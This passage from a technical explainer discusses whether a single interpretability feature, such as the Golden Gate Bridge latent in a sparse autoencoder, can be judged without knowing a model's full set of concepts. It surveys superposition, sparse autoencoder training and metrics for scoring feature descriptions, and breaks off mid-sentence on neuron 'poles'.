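# Can a Model's Feature Be Judged Interpretable Without Knowing the Model's Full Set of Concepts?

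## What a feature is and what it means to judge one

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. Its basic unit is the feature, a candidate piece of what the network represents, such as a single neuron or a direction in the space of the network's internal states. Researchers find features, describe them in words and score the descriptions, usually one feature at a time. Nobody has a complete list of what any large network represents, and researchers disagree about how much judging one feature means without such a list.

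### A latent for a bridge

Probably the best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the internal states of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet as sums of a few entries from a dictionary of about 34 million. Each entry is called a latent. Nearly all of the highest activations of latent 31,164,353 are on references to the bridge. It also fires on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and on photographs of the bridge, although the team trained the SAE only on text. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

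The dictionary that contains this latent is incomplete, as Templeton and colleagues say. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the latent's strong activations well. It fits the weak ones less well, since they include other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand activating passages from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that the median passage that activates the latent is irrelevant to the bridge on this scale, and compares the label to naming water "the drowning liquid". One commenter replied that strong activations deserve more weight because removing them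 disturbs the model's predictions more. Templeton and colleagues take the same position.

They also offer several explanations for the weak firing. The strength might encode the model's confidence or how central an example is, or the label might be slightly off. The SAE might also have failed to separate the bridge from neighbouring features, or those neighbours might be interfering with the reading. Because the last two explanations involve other features, telling a wrong label from a noisy reading can depend on knowing the other features, even for a latent this clean.

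### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long vector of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The running vector is called the residual stream, and the bridge latent comes from the residual stream halfway through the model. The numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input are its activations.

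Single coordinates are the obvious units to try, and they make sense in some layers. Inside a transformer's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes those coordinates, called neurons, special. Nothing singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. If we multiply all the embeddings by an invertible matrix $M$ and apply $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow, we get an identical model with entirely different coordinates. In such a space, the natural candidate for a unit is a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of coordinates. The strength of the feature is then roughly how far the activation vector extends along that direction.

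Even neurons are often poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model trained for the paper, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one is called monosemantic.

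The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. If each feature is rarely active, few are active at once, and the nonlinearity can filter out much of this interference. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept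 all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In these toy networks the experimenters had made the features, so Elhage and colleagues could call superposition the "ground truth" of the model. Nobody knows the full set of features in a large language model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in such models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example of this with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the network has to guess among three tokens whenever A is absent, and its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires on A and on B, the network always guesses between two, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training reduces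 the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

Recent work has also somewhat strengthened the case for treating neurons as units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons are consistently less polysemantic in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. It would therefore be premature to assume that the real units must be the ones an SAE finds.

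### How a sparse autoencoder makes a dictionary

An SAE has two halves. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector, with $D$ numbers, and $F$ for the number of latents, with $F$ much larger than $D$. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder computes $a_i$, the strength with which latent $i$ fires on $\mathbf{x}$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

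Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the row of encoder weights for latent $i$, the pattern it looks for. The bias $b_i$ works as an adjustable threshold, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

The reconstruction is $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the constant offset is $\mathbf{c}$, and $\mathbf{d}_i$, a column of decoder weights, is the direction that latent $i$ contributes. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise

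$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\left(a_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\|_2 + \dots + a_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|_2\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training activations and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, charges for total activity, and $\lambda$ sets the price. Charging for the bare number of active latents would be more direct, but that number gives gradient descent almost no slope to follow. The factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$ closes a loophole: without it, the SAE could shrink every $a_i$ and lengthen every decoder column to match, and so lower the penalty while changing nothing. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the choice of $\lambda$ as a trade-off. A high value loses information, and a low one gives denser activity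 that people find harder to read.

Researchers usually describe the result with three numbers. Width, $F$, is the number of latents in the dictionary. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reproduces, $1-\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2/\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$, where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation vector. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths of about 1, 4 and 34 million, each with an L0 under 300 and an explained variance of at least 65%.

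None of these numbers is a count of concepts. The unexplained third of the variance could come from a few common concepts or a vast number of rare ones. The dictionary's width is a poor guide too, since about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which left some 12 million live ones. As a rule of thumb, the team found that a concept has about an even chance of getting its own latent once its frequency in the training data reaches roughly one over the number of live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need about a billion live latents to have that chance.

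### Real, describable, or a good unit

Calling the bridge latent "interpretable" can mean at least three things, and papers often switch between them. Anthropic's public announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, identified the feature with "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" in the model, which suggests all three.

A feature is *real* if the network represents the concept or uses it, and these are separate claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Position* using the example of a model's refusals. If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model may not use the information there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they have a causal effect, at least on the prompts tested. Neither result is enough to identify *the* refusal mechanism. There is evidence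 of both kinds for the bridge latent, but the steering experiment pushed it far outside its normal range, so it is less clear how the model uses it at ordinary strengths.

A feature is *describable* if people can say when it fires. Most scoring methods test this, typically by checking whether a description predicts activations on new text. Such a test can be incomplete. Templeton and colleagues could check that the Golden Gate Bridge was present when the latent fired strongly, but they had trouble measuring sensitivity, the share of texts about the bridge on which it fires at all. A feature can also be real without being describable. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and add that it need not have a natural human description. Elhage and colleagues imagine the protein-folding model AlphaFold discovering a chemical structure that no chemist yet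 understands.

A feature is a *good unit* if it belongs in the best decomposition of the network. Suppose a vision model has one direction for cats and another for cars. The directions cat+car and cat−car span the same plane, so they can rebuild the same activations. A person could easily describe cat+car ("cats and cars"), and pushing the network along it would presumably affect what it does with both. Most researchers would still say that cat and car are the units and the other two are mixtures. One reason is economy, because a picture with only a cat needs one unit from the first pair but both from the second. Judging economy requires comparing whole descriptions of the network, so nobody could do it by examining cat+car alone. For SAEs, this comparison has not so far identified a single best decomposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls SAE features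 underdetermined, because other decompositions of the same activity are available, and a wider dictionary will often replace one broad latent with several narrower ones.

According to Bricken and colleagues, people should be able to interpret when each feature in a useful decomposition is active and what it does downstream, and the features together should explain a significant portion of what the layer does. People can check the first two criteria one feature at a time, but the third applies only to a set of features.

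### Which full set?

"The full set of concepts" is just as ambiguous. It may mean the units the network actually computes with, if there is such a set. It may mean the dictionary that a method has learned, which is fully known (the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 33,554,432 entries) but would have been different with another width or $\lambda$. Or it may mean a list of human concepts, which people can write out for London boroughs or chemical elements but hardly for everything.

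The borough result involves all three. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt that named a concept, took the five latents that fired most strongly on its last token, had Claude 3 Sonnet write explanations of them, and asked a human rater whether any explanation singled out that concept. This compares a learned dictionary with a human list. They inferred from the gaps that the model contains many more features than they had found, which is a claim about the network's own units. That inference holds only if the network has a separate unit for each borough. They give a reason to doubt this themselves, since a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. The dictionary clearly lacks entries that people would look for, but this test can't show how much of the network's own set it lacks, if the network has one.

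The two standard research strategies also start from different sets. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) contrasts reverse engineering, in which researchers split a network into components and then ask what each one does, with concept-based work, in which they start from human concepts and look for components that match. Researchers using either strategy hope to find the network's own units. The difficulty in reverse engineering is deciding where to "carve" the network, since it does not divide naturally into neurons or other architectural parts.

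### Where the question comes from

Much of the present argument goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, was too broad because it would count mixtures such as cat+car. The second, any property that people understand, was too narrow because a model like AlphaFold might use properties that people don't yet understand. Elhage and colleagues worked with the third, a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular and were not committed to it. It is also awkward to apply to one feature in one model, because it depends on what a larger network would do, and that network may not exist.

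The same paper treats decomposability as the most important property of representations. A network is decomposable if its activations split into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. Bricken and colleagues explain that this matters because the space of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model, and they see no way to understand that space except through components that people can understand one at a time. Decomposability concerns the values of features, so it implies that the bridge latent keeps its meaning when a latent for fog becomes more active, but it leaves open whether the bridge latent keeps its meaning when someone adds a fog latent to a dictionary that had none.

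Researchers also haven't settled whether networks consist of features at all. Bricken and colleagues stayed neutral on whether features are what models are made of or "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they took the fact that similar features recur across models as a hint that models are made of them. Lewis Smith, in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), accepts that networks represent many concepts as directions but considers the stronger claim, that they represent everything this way, much more speculative.

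These disagreements have led to four positions. On the local view, researchers can judge a feature by itself, from what makes it fire and what happens when they change it. On the set view, a feature counts as a good unit only as a member of a set that is jointly complete, free of duplicates and sparse. Zhang and Wang (2026) develop this view most explicitly, in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. On the role view, researchers identify a feature by what produces it and what later parts of the network do with it. On the use view, a feature is good enough if it helps with a specific task, such as predicting, monitoring or changing what the model does.

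## How a single feature is scored

Methods for scoring a single feature differ in how much the researcher must supply. Some need only texts and the feature's activations on them. Most also need a written description of the feature, and a few need a list of labelled concepts to compare it with. Each addition makes the score depend more on concepts other than the feature's own.

### The intruder test

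If a feature responds to one thing, the texts that activate it should visibly have something in common. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test this without describing the feature. They show a person or a language model four short texts that activate the feature and one "intruder" that doesn't, and ask which is the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They highlight the tokens that activate the feature, and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder so that missing highlights don't give it away. The four activating texts come from the same decile of activation strength, and the final score averages over the deciles, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

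The researchers took the test on 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored somewhat lower on the same test, but its scores ranked the latents much as the human scores did (a Spearman correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order). Two people agreed with each other about equally well on 40 latents, with a correlation of 0.87. The judge needs some ability, since Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders. The researchers also know what SAE latents tend to look like, so other people may find fewer than 65%.

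In a variant of the test, all five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile. If activation depended only on whether a concept was present, strong and weak activations would look alike and the judge would have to guess. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weakest text among the strongest ones 51% of the time. It picked out a strong text among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because weak activations are so varied that one of them looks odder than the strong text. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, with its clean strong activations and miscellaneous weak ones, therefore seems fairly typical.

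Even this test depends slightly on the rest of the dictionary, because the intruder has to activate some other latent. This hardly matters in practice, because these SAEs keep up to 32 latents active at a time, so almost any text qualifies. The intruder's similarity to the other texts matters much more. For the bridge latent, a recipe would be an easy intruder and a paragraph about another suspension bridge would be a hard one, and random sampling will mostly produce easy ones. A high score shows that people can see a pattern, but not that they know exactly what it covers. A mixed feature could also pass. If a latent fires on cats and on cars, a judge who sees two texts about cats, two about cars and one about tax law will probably choose the one about tax law.

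### Describing a feature and predicting when it fires

The usual test of a feature is whether a written description of it predicts its activations. This became standard after *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied it to GPT-2. GPT-4 read texts along with a neuron's activations on them, wrote a short explanation, and then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

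Pipelines for SAEs work in much the same way. In the version that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, the researchers first run the model on ten million tokens and record when each latent fires. A second model, the explainer, sees 40 texts that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and writes a description. A third model, the judge, gets the description and a new set of texts. One latent in the paper fires in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return. The judge can use such a description in three ways:

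- In simulation, which is the original method, it predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token.
- In detection, it reads a whole text without any marks and says whether the latent fires anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, it sees a text with some tokens marked and says whether those are the tokens that the description picks out.

For simulation, write $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ for the predicted one, and a bar for an average. The score is

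$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The score does not depend on scale, so a judge that gets the pattern right but halves every strength still scores 1. Detection and fuzzing are at least five times cheaper because they are simple yes-or-no tasks.

The three tasks expose different mistakes. *Open source automated interpretability* gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". If the description just says "the word stop", the judge in simulation will mark every "stop", but the correlation can still be high because the usual test texts include many on which the latent does fire. Similarly, a description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can score well in fuzzing and noticeably worse in detection. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using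 more than one method.

The examples shown to the explainer also affect the result. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the strongest activations, it wrote concise descriptions that fitted those texts but missed many weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range produced descriptions that covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful. A researcher who tested descriptions only on the strongest activations would not notice that they missed weaker ones.

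All of these scores concern what makes a feature fire and leave out what the feature does when it fires. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The same description would predict its activations equally well in either case. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates in predicting when a neuron fires and little or no value in predicting what it does.

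Paulo and colleagues therefore also score descriptions of a feature's effects. They generate some text normally and some while pushing the model along the feature's direction, and measure how much more probable the description $z$ becomes for a judge that has read the altered text:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid\text{altered text})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid\text{ordinary text})\right]$$

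The push has to be equally strong for every feature, because a hard enough push makes almost any feature easy to describe (the model just repeats the same few words). One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the inputs that activate it. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above guessing. Across the latents they tested, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. A feature can therefore score low on text prediction because the explainer described the inputs that activate it rather than its effect on the model's output.

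### Do model judges agree with people?

Language models do nearly all the judging because there are millions of latents to score. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts, on a scale from 1 to 4, and compared the ratings with the automatic scores. Fuzzing agreed best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. These correlations are moderate, but perfect agreement was unlikely because the people were rating fit while the models were making predictions.

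*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, makes a closer comparison by having three annotators do the same job as the models. For each of 30 latents, they read activating texts, wrote a description, and predicted whether the latent would fire on 15 new texts, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between human and model *scores* averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

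Those two numbers are probably consistent. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements per person. With 15 predictions for each latent, a single disagreement can move a latent's score by almost seven percentage points, which is enough to change the ranking when most latents score around 90%. A model judge can therefore be a good substitute for a person when researchers average over a whole dictionary, but an unreliable one when they want to judge a single latent.

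Some test texts are also hard for any judge to classify. In Jin and colleagues' example prompt, the description is about round or circular shapes, and one test text mentions "the eleventh round" of a racing series. A judge who takes the description literally will say no, while one who suspects that the latent responds to the word "round" itself will say yes.

Average scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the automatic interpretability test from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations, five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. The mean score was 0.839, and Chanin calculated that a difference between two single runs is meaningful only if it is at least 0.016. Four of the five training methods that Jin and colleagues compare score between 0.912 and 0.924. Chanin's threshold comes from a different SAE and is only a rough guide,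 but by that standard the four are tied.

*DECODE* (2026) points out that nobody has correct descriptions of SAE features to check against, and that different explainer models often contradict each other about the same feature. Checking a new description against an older automatic one can therefore be badly misleading. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 cases in which a model judge had given a new explanation a low score because it differed from the existing label. The new explanation was at fault in only 27% of them. Poor existing labels accounted for 43.5% and mistakes by the judge for another 11%. Simulation, detection and fuzzing are better grounded because they compare the description with the activations themselves, which researchers can measure exactly, but which activations to use is still an open question.

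### Precision, recall and rare features

Suppose a judge reads a set of inputs and accepts those that fit the description. Two ratios measure how well this predicts when the feature fires. *Precision* is the share of the accepted inputs on which the feature fires. *Recall* is the share of the inputs on which the feature fires that the judge accepts. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and is low if either is low:

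$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the difference with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. Four candidate labels then do as follows (the F1 column follows from the other two):

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
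| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives it the same score as "dog", which is too narrow. Of the three measures, only F1 ranks "pet" above both. Oikarinen and colleagues show that one of the most common checks, in which raters look at a feature's strongest examples and say whether the label fits, measures only recall. The ratings of the bridge latent have the same limit. Measuring precision requires inputs that fit the label, whether or not the feature fires on them. If the judge recognises the concept reliably, the description's precision equals the feature's sensitivity.

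With six pictures, half of which activate the neuron, these problems are easy to see. SAE latents fire far more rarely, and rarity changes the arithmetic. Imagine a feature that fires on one token in 10,000. A judge using its description accepts 90% of the tokens on which it fires and 1% of the others. A common summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups:

$$\frac{90\%+99\%}{2}=94.5\%$$

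That looks excellent. Now let the judge read a million tokens of ordinary text. The feature fires on 100 of them, and the judge accepts 90. The judge also accepts 1% of the other 999,900, which is about 9,999 tokens. Of the 10,089 tokens it accepts, only 90 are true cases, so precision is about 0.9%. In general, if the feature fires on a share $\pi$ of the inputs and the judge wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the rest,

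$$P=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)f}$$

In this example, at least half of the accepted tokens will be true cases only if the judge wrongly accepts no more than about one token in 11,000.

The mix of test examples matters as much as the choice of formula. In ordinary text, this description has an F1 of about 0.02. On a test set of 100 active and 100 inactive tokens, the same judge with the same error rates would accept 90 of the active tokens and 1 of the inactive ones, giving the same description a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94. Test sets normally use equal numbers. Paulo and colleagues, for example, compare designs using 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per latent, although by their own figures activating texts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts. Balancing the set makes sense because a random sample of 200 texts would usually contain no activating text. But 100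 inactive examples are too few to reveal a small error rate. Even if the judge wrongly accepts none of them, its true rate of wrong acceptance could still be around 3%, which would lower this description's precision in ordinary text to about 0.3%.

Oikarinen and colleagues test metrics for this kind of weakness. They start with the right label for a neuron, apply it to random extra inputs until it covers twice as many, and check whether the score drops by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score should clearly drop, since half of the inputs with the label are now wrong. For a feature that fires once in 10,000 inputs, balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.99995, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. They also check whether the score drops when they remove half of the correct labels. Of 18 metrics, only five passed both tests, including F1 and ordinary correlation. But correlation failed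 when half of the test inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly and half were random, a mixture that Bills and colleagues introduced and later work on SAEs often copied. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why some GPT-4 explanations had high simulation scores but poor F1.

Whether a precision of 0.9% makes a description bad depends on what the description is for. It is adequate for browsing a dictionary to get an idea of what it contains, but not for predicting when the feature will fire in a million documents.

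So far the inactive examples have been a random sample. Researchers can also choose harder ones, which can completely change the result. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of research papers, with an F1 above 0.95 against other tokens. But titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were mostly section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score. *SAEExplainer* (2026) used a much harder test, in which people chose between a text that strongly activates a latent and one that is similar in meaning but doesn't activate it at all. A vague description doesn't help much with that choice. For the feature that detects "stop" after "don't", random negatives will seldom contain "stop", so the description "the word stop" would look very good against them. It would look useless against a set of near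 misses, which might contain "stop" every time.

To build a set of near misses, however, a researcher has to know what the feature might be confused with. Section headings, for example, are an obvious alternative to paper titles, but only once someone has thought of them. Testing a single feature therefore depends on knowledge of other concepts, even though the formula for the score doesn't include them.

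The way researchers prepare the examples can also give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests of GPT-2 latents stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The inactive examples had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and the active ones had 1.9. A rule that only counts the marks, without reading the description or the text, had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that judged the examples. The rule depended on information about how many marks the inactive examples carry, but a version without that information still got 90.2% on 500 new latents, compared with 84.4% for the models.

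Chen found no sign that the judges relied on the cue. Removing it barely changed the scores of the one stored judge tested, a Llama model. The study also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Descriptions do carry information: when a different model predicted activations on ordinary stretches of text, its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the truth if it had the right description and 0.01 if it had another feature's. But a score of 84% is poor evidence of this when a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher. Chen suggests reporting the result of the best such rule next to every score.

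### Matching features to labelled concepts

A third group of methods starts from concepts that people have already labelled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use photographs of birds with labels for attributes such as the colour or pattern of each body part, and everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them. They pass the images through vision models and train SAEs on the resulting activations. For each attribute, they look for the latent whose firing best matches the labels, as measured by F1. (Here the latent predicts the label rather than the other way round. That swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 the same.)

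Often no single latent matches well. For example, "striped belly" might correspond to one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Klotz and colleagues therefore also score small groups of latents. They start with the best latent, set aside the images it accounts for, and add the latent that best covers the rest. They repeat this until another latent no longer improves F1 or the group has three members. They also subtract the score that an untrained SAE of the same size gets, because larger dictionaries offer more chances of an accidental match.

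A latent could still match an attribute by coincidence, for instance by responding to leaves if birds with spotted breasts tend to appear against them. To check, the researchers made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, using an image editor to turn a plain breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background. The latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. For a single pair, let $\delta_{\text{add}}$ be 1 if the group for the added attribute goes from inactive to active, −1 if it goes from active to inactive, and 0 if nothing changes. Define $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ in the same way for the removed attribute. The score, called TAPAScore, is the average of $\delta_{\text{add}}$ minus the average of $\delta_{\text{rem}}$, so its maximum on the bird images is 2. For the everyday scenes, the researchers only remove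 objects, so the maximum is 1.

Klotz and colleagues tried dictionaries with between 128 and 4,096 latents. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better by F1, but in several cases they did worse on the edited images. A dictionary that covers more therefore doesn't always have latents that respond more reliably to the concepts people match them with. With TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each input, the match to the bird labels improved up to 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four types of SAE got worse on the edited images at the largest sizes. However, JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, held roughly steady on the birds when groups of latents were allowed, and Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, kept improving on the scenes up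 to 2,048 latents. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

Scoring a feature against labelled data, unlike scoring a written description, doesn't require trusting a model's reading of a sentence, but it does depend on which concepts people have labelled. If no one has labelled the birds for wet feathers, a latent that responds perfectly to wet feathers will look like a failure. The best-matching label can also be slightly wrong and still score well. Suppose the list contains "dog", "cat" and "animal" but not "pet". The best match for the neuron that fires on dogs and cats is then "dog", with an F1 of 0.80. Adding "pet" to the list would change the best label, even though the neuron stayed the same.

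How well should a feature match a concept before we say that it has learned it? Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and define three levels of match. In *detection* (unrelated to the scoring task with the same name), the feature fires on essentially every example of the concept and possibly on much else. A latent for animals detects dogs. In *separation*, it fires on every example and on nothing else in the data. In *approximation*, it also has to stay mostly silent on inputs outside the data. If $C$ is the concept and $\theta$ the set of inputs in the data on which the feature fires, then

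$$\text{detection: } \mu(C\setminus\theta)=0,\qquad \text{separation: } \theta=C$$

where $\mu$ measures how common inputs are in the data and $C\setminus\theta$ is the part of the concept that the feature misses. Approximation allows a small error but counts it over the whole activation space, including regions where the data has no examples.

Detection depends only on the concept and the feature, while separation also depends on what else is in the data. A latent that fires on both dogs and wolves separates dogs perfectly if the data contains no wolves, but not once a wolf is added. Zhang and colleagues prove that one latent of a standard ReLU SAE can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can put all its examples on one side and everything else on the other. A concept surrounded by others fails this condition, however well the SAE is trained. Several latents together may still succeed,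 because each can exclude a different neighbouring concept. In one artificial case, the best single latent reached an F1 of 0.41, and requiring seven latents to fire together raised it to 0.89.

Their test on a language model shows that a high score can accompany a poor match. In 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, they looked for latents that correspond to the first letter of a token, a concept that is unambiguous and fully labelled. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fires on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The latent's firing closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for *b* also fired on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". They tried to describe such latents' behaviour with rules, and the rule for *b* scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the entire vocabulary was only 0.55. They suggest that the SAE had learned roughly "the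 letter near the start". They could discover this because the vocabulary is finite and they could check all of it.

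## The case for judging a feature by itself

Supporters of the local view argue that researchers can test a description of a neuron or latent without listing what the network's other units represent. After training, each neuron or latent is a fixed function that returns one number for each input. "Fires on V-shaped outlines" is a claim about that function, and a single picture can count against it. A researcher can check it by showing the network some Vs and some other shapes and reading off the numbers. To test a claim about the unit's effects, the researcher switches the unit off and looks at what changes in the output.

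Such tests do use other concepts, since someone has to choose the near misses, but researchers can draw these from general knowledge without an inventory of the network's concepts. A researcher who later thinks of a new near miss can add it to the test, and the earlier results still stand. On this view, a verdict reached without knowing the full set of concepts is open to revision, much as any scientific finding is open to revision by future experiments.

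The argument is stronger for neurons than for SAE latents. A latent depends on the dictionary's width and the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, so a newly trained SAE may not contain the same one. A neuron is part of the network and stays the same however many other neurons people describe. The nonlinearity also acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to treat neurons as units even before anyone interprets them.

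The main recent evidence concerns neurons and comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) contrasts two approaches. Researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits and run experiments on them, or they can start from a list of hypothesised features and try to extract them all. Cammarata thinks the field turned to the second approach because it misread the early evidence about neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports detailed measurements on one language model.

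### What changed after 2023

In 2023, neurons looked almost impossible to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of a one-layer language model out of 14 on a rubric, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, in which GPT-4 explained GPT-2's neurons, found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata counts each neuron's two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, allowing for minor related uses, while about 7% combine two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained.

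A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current language models can fire in two directions because the activation is a product:

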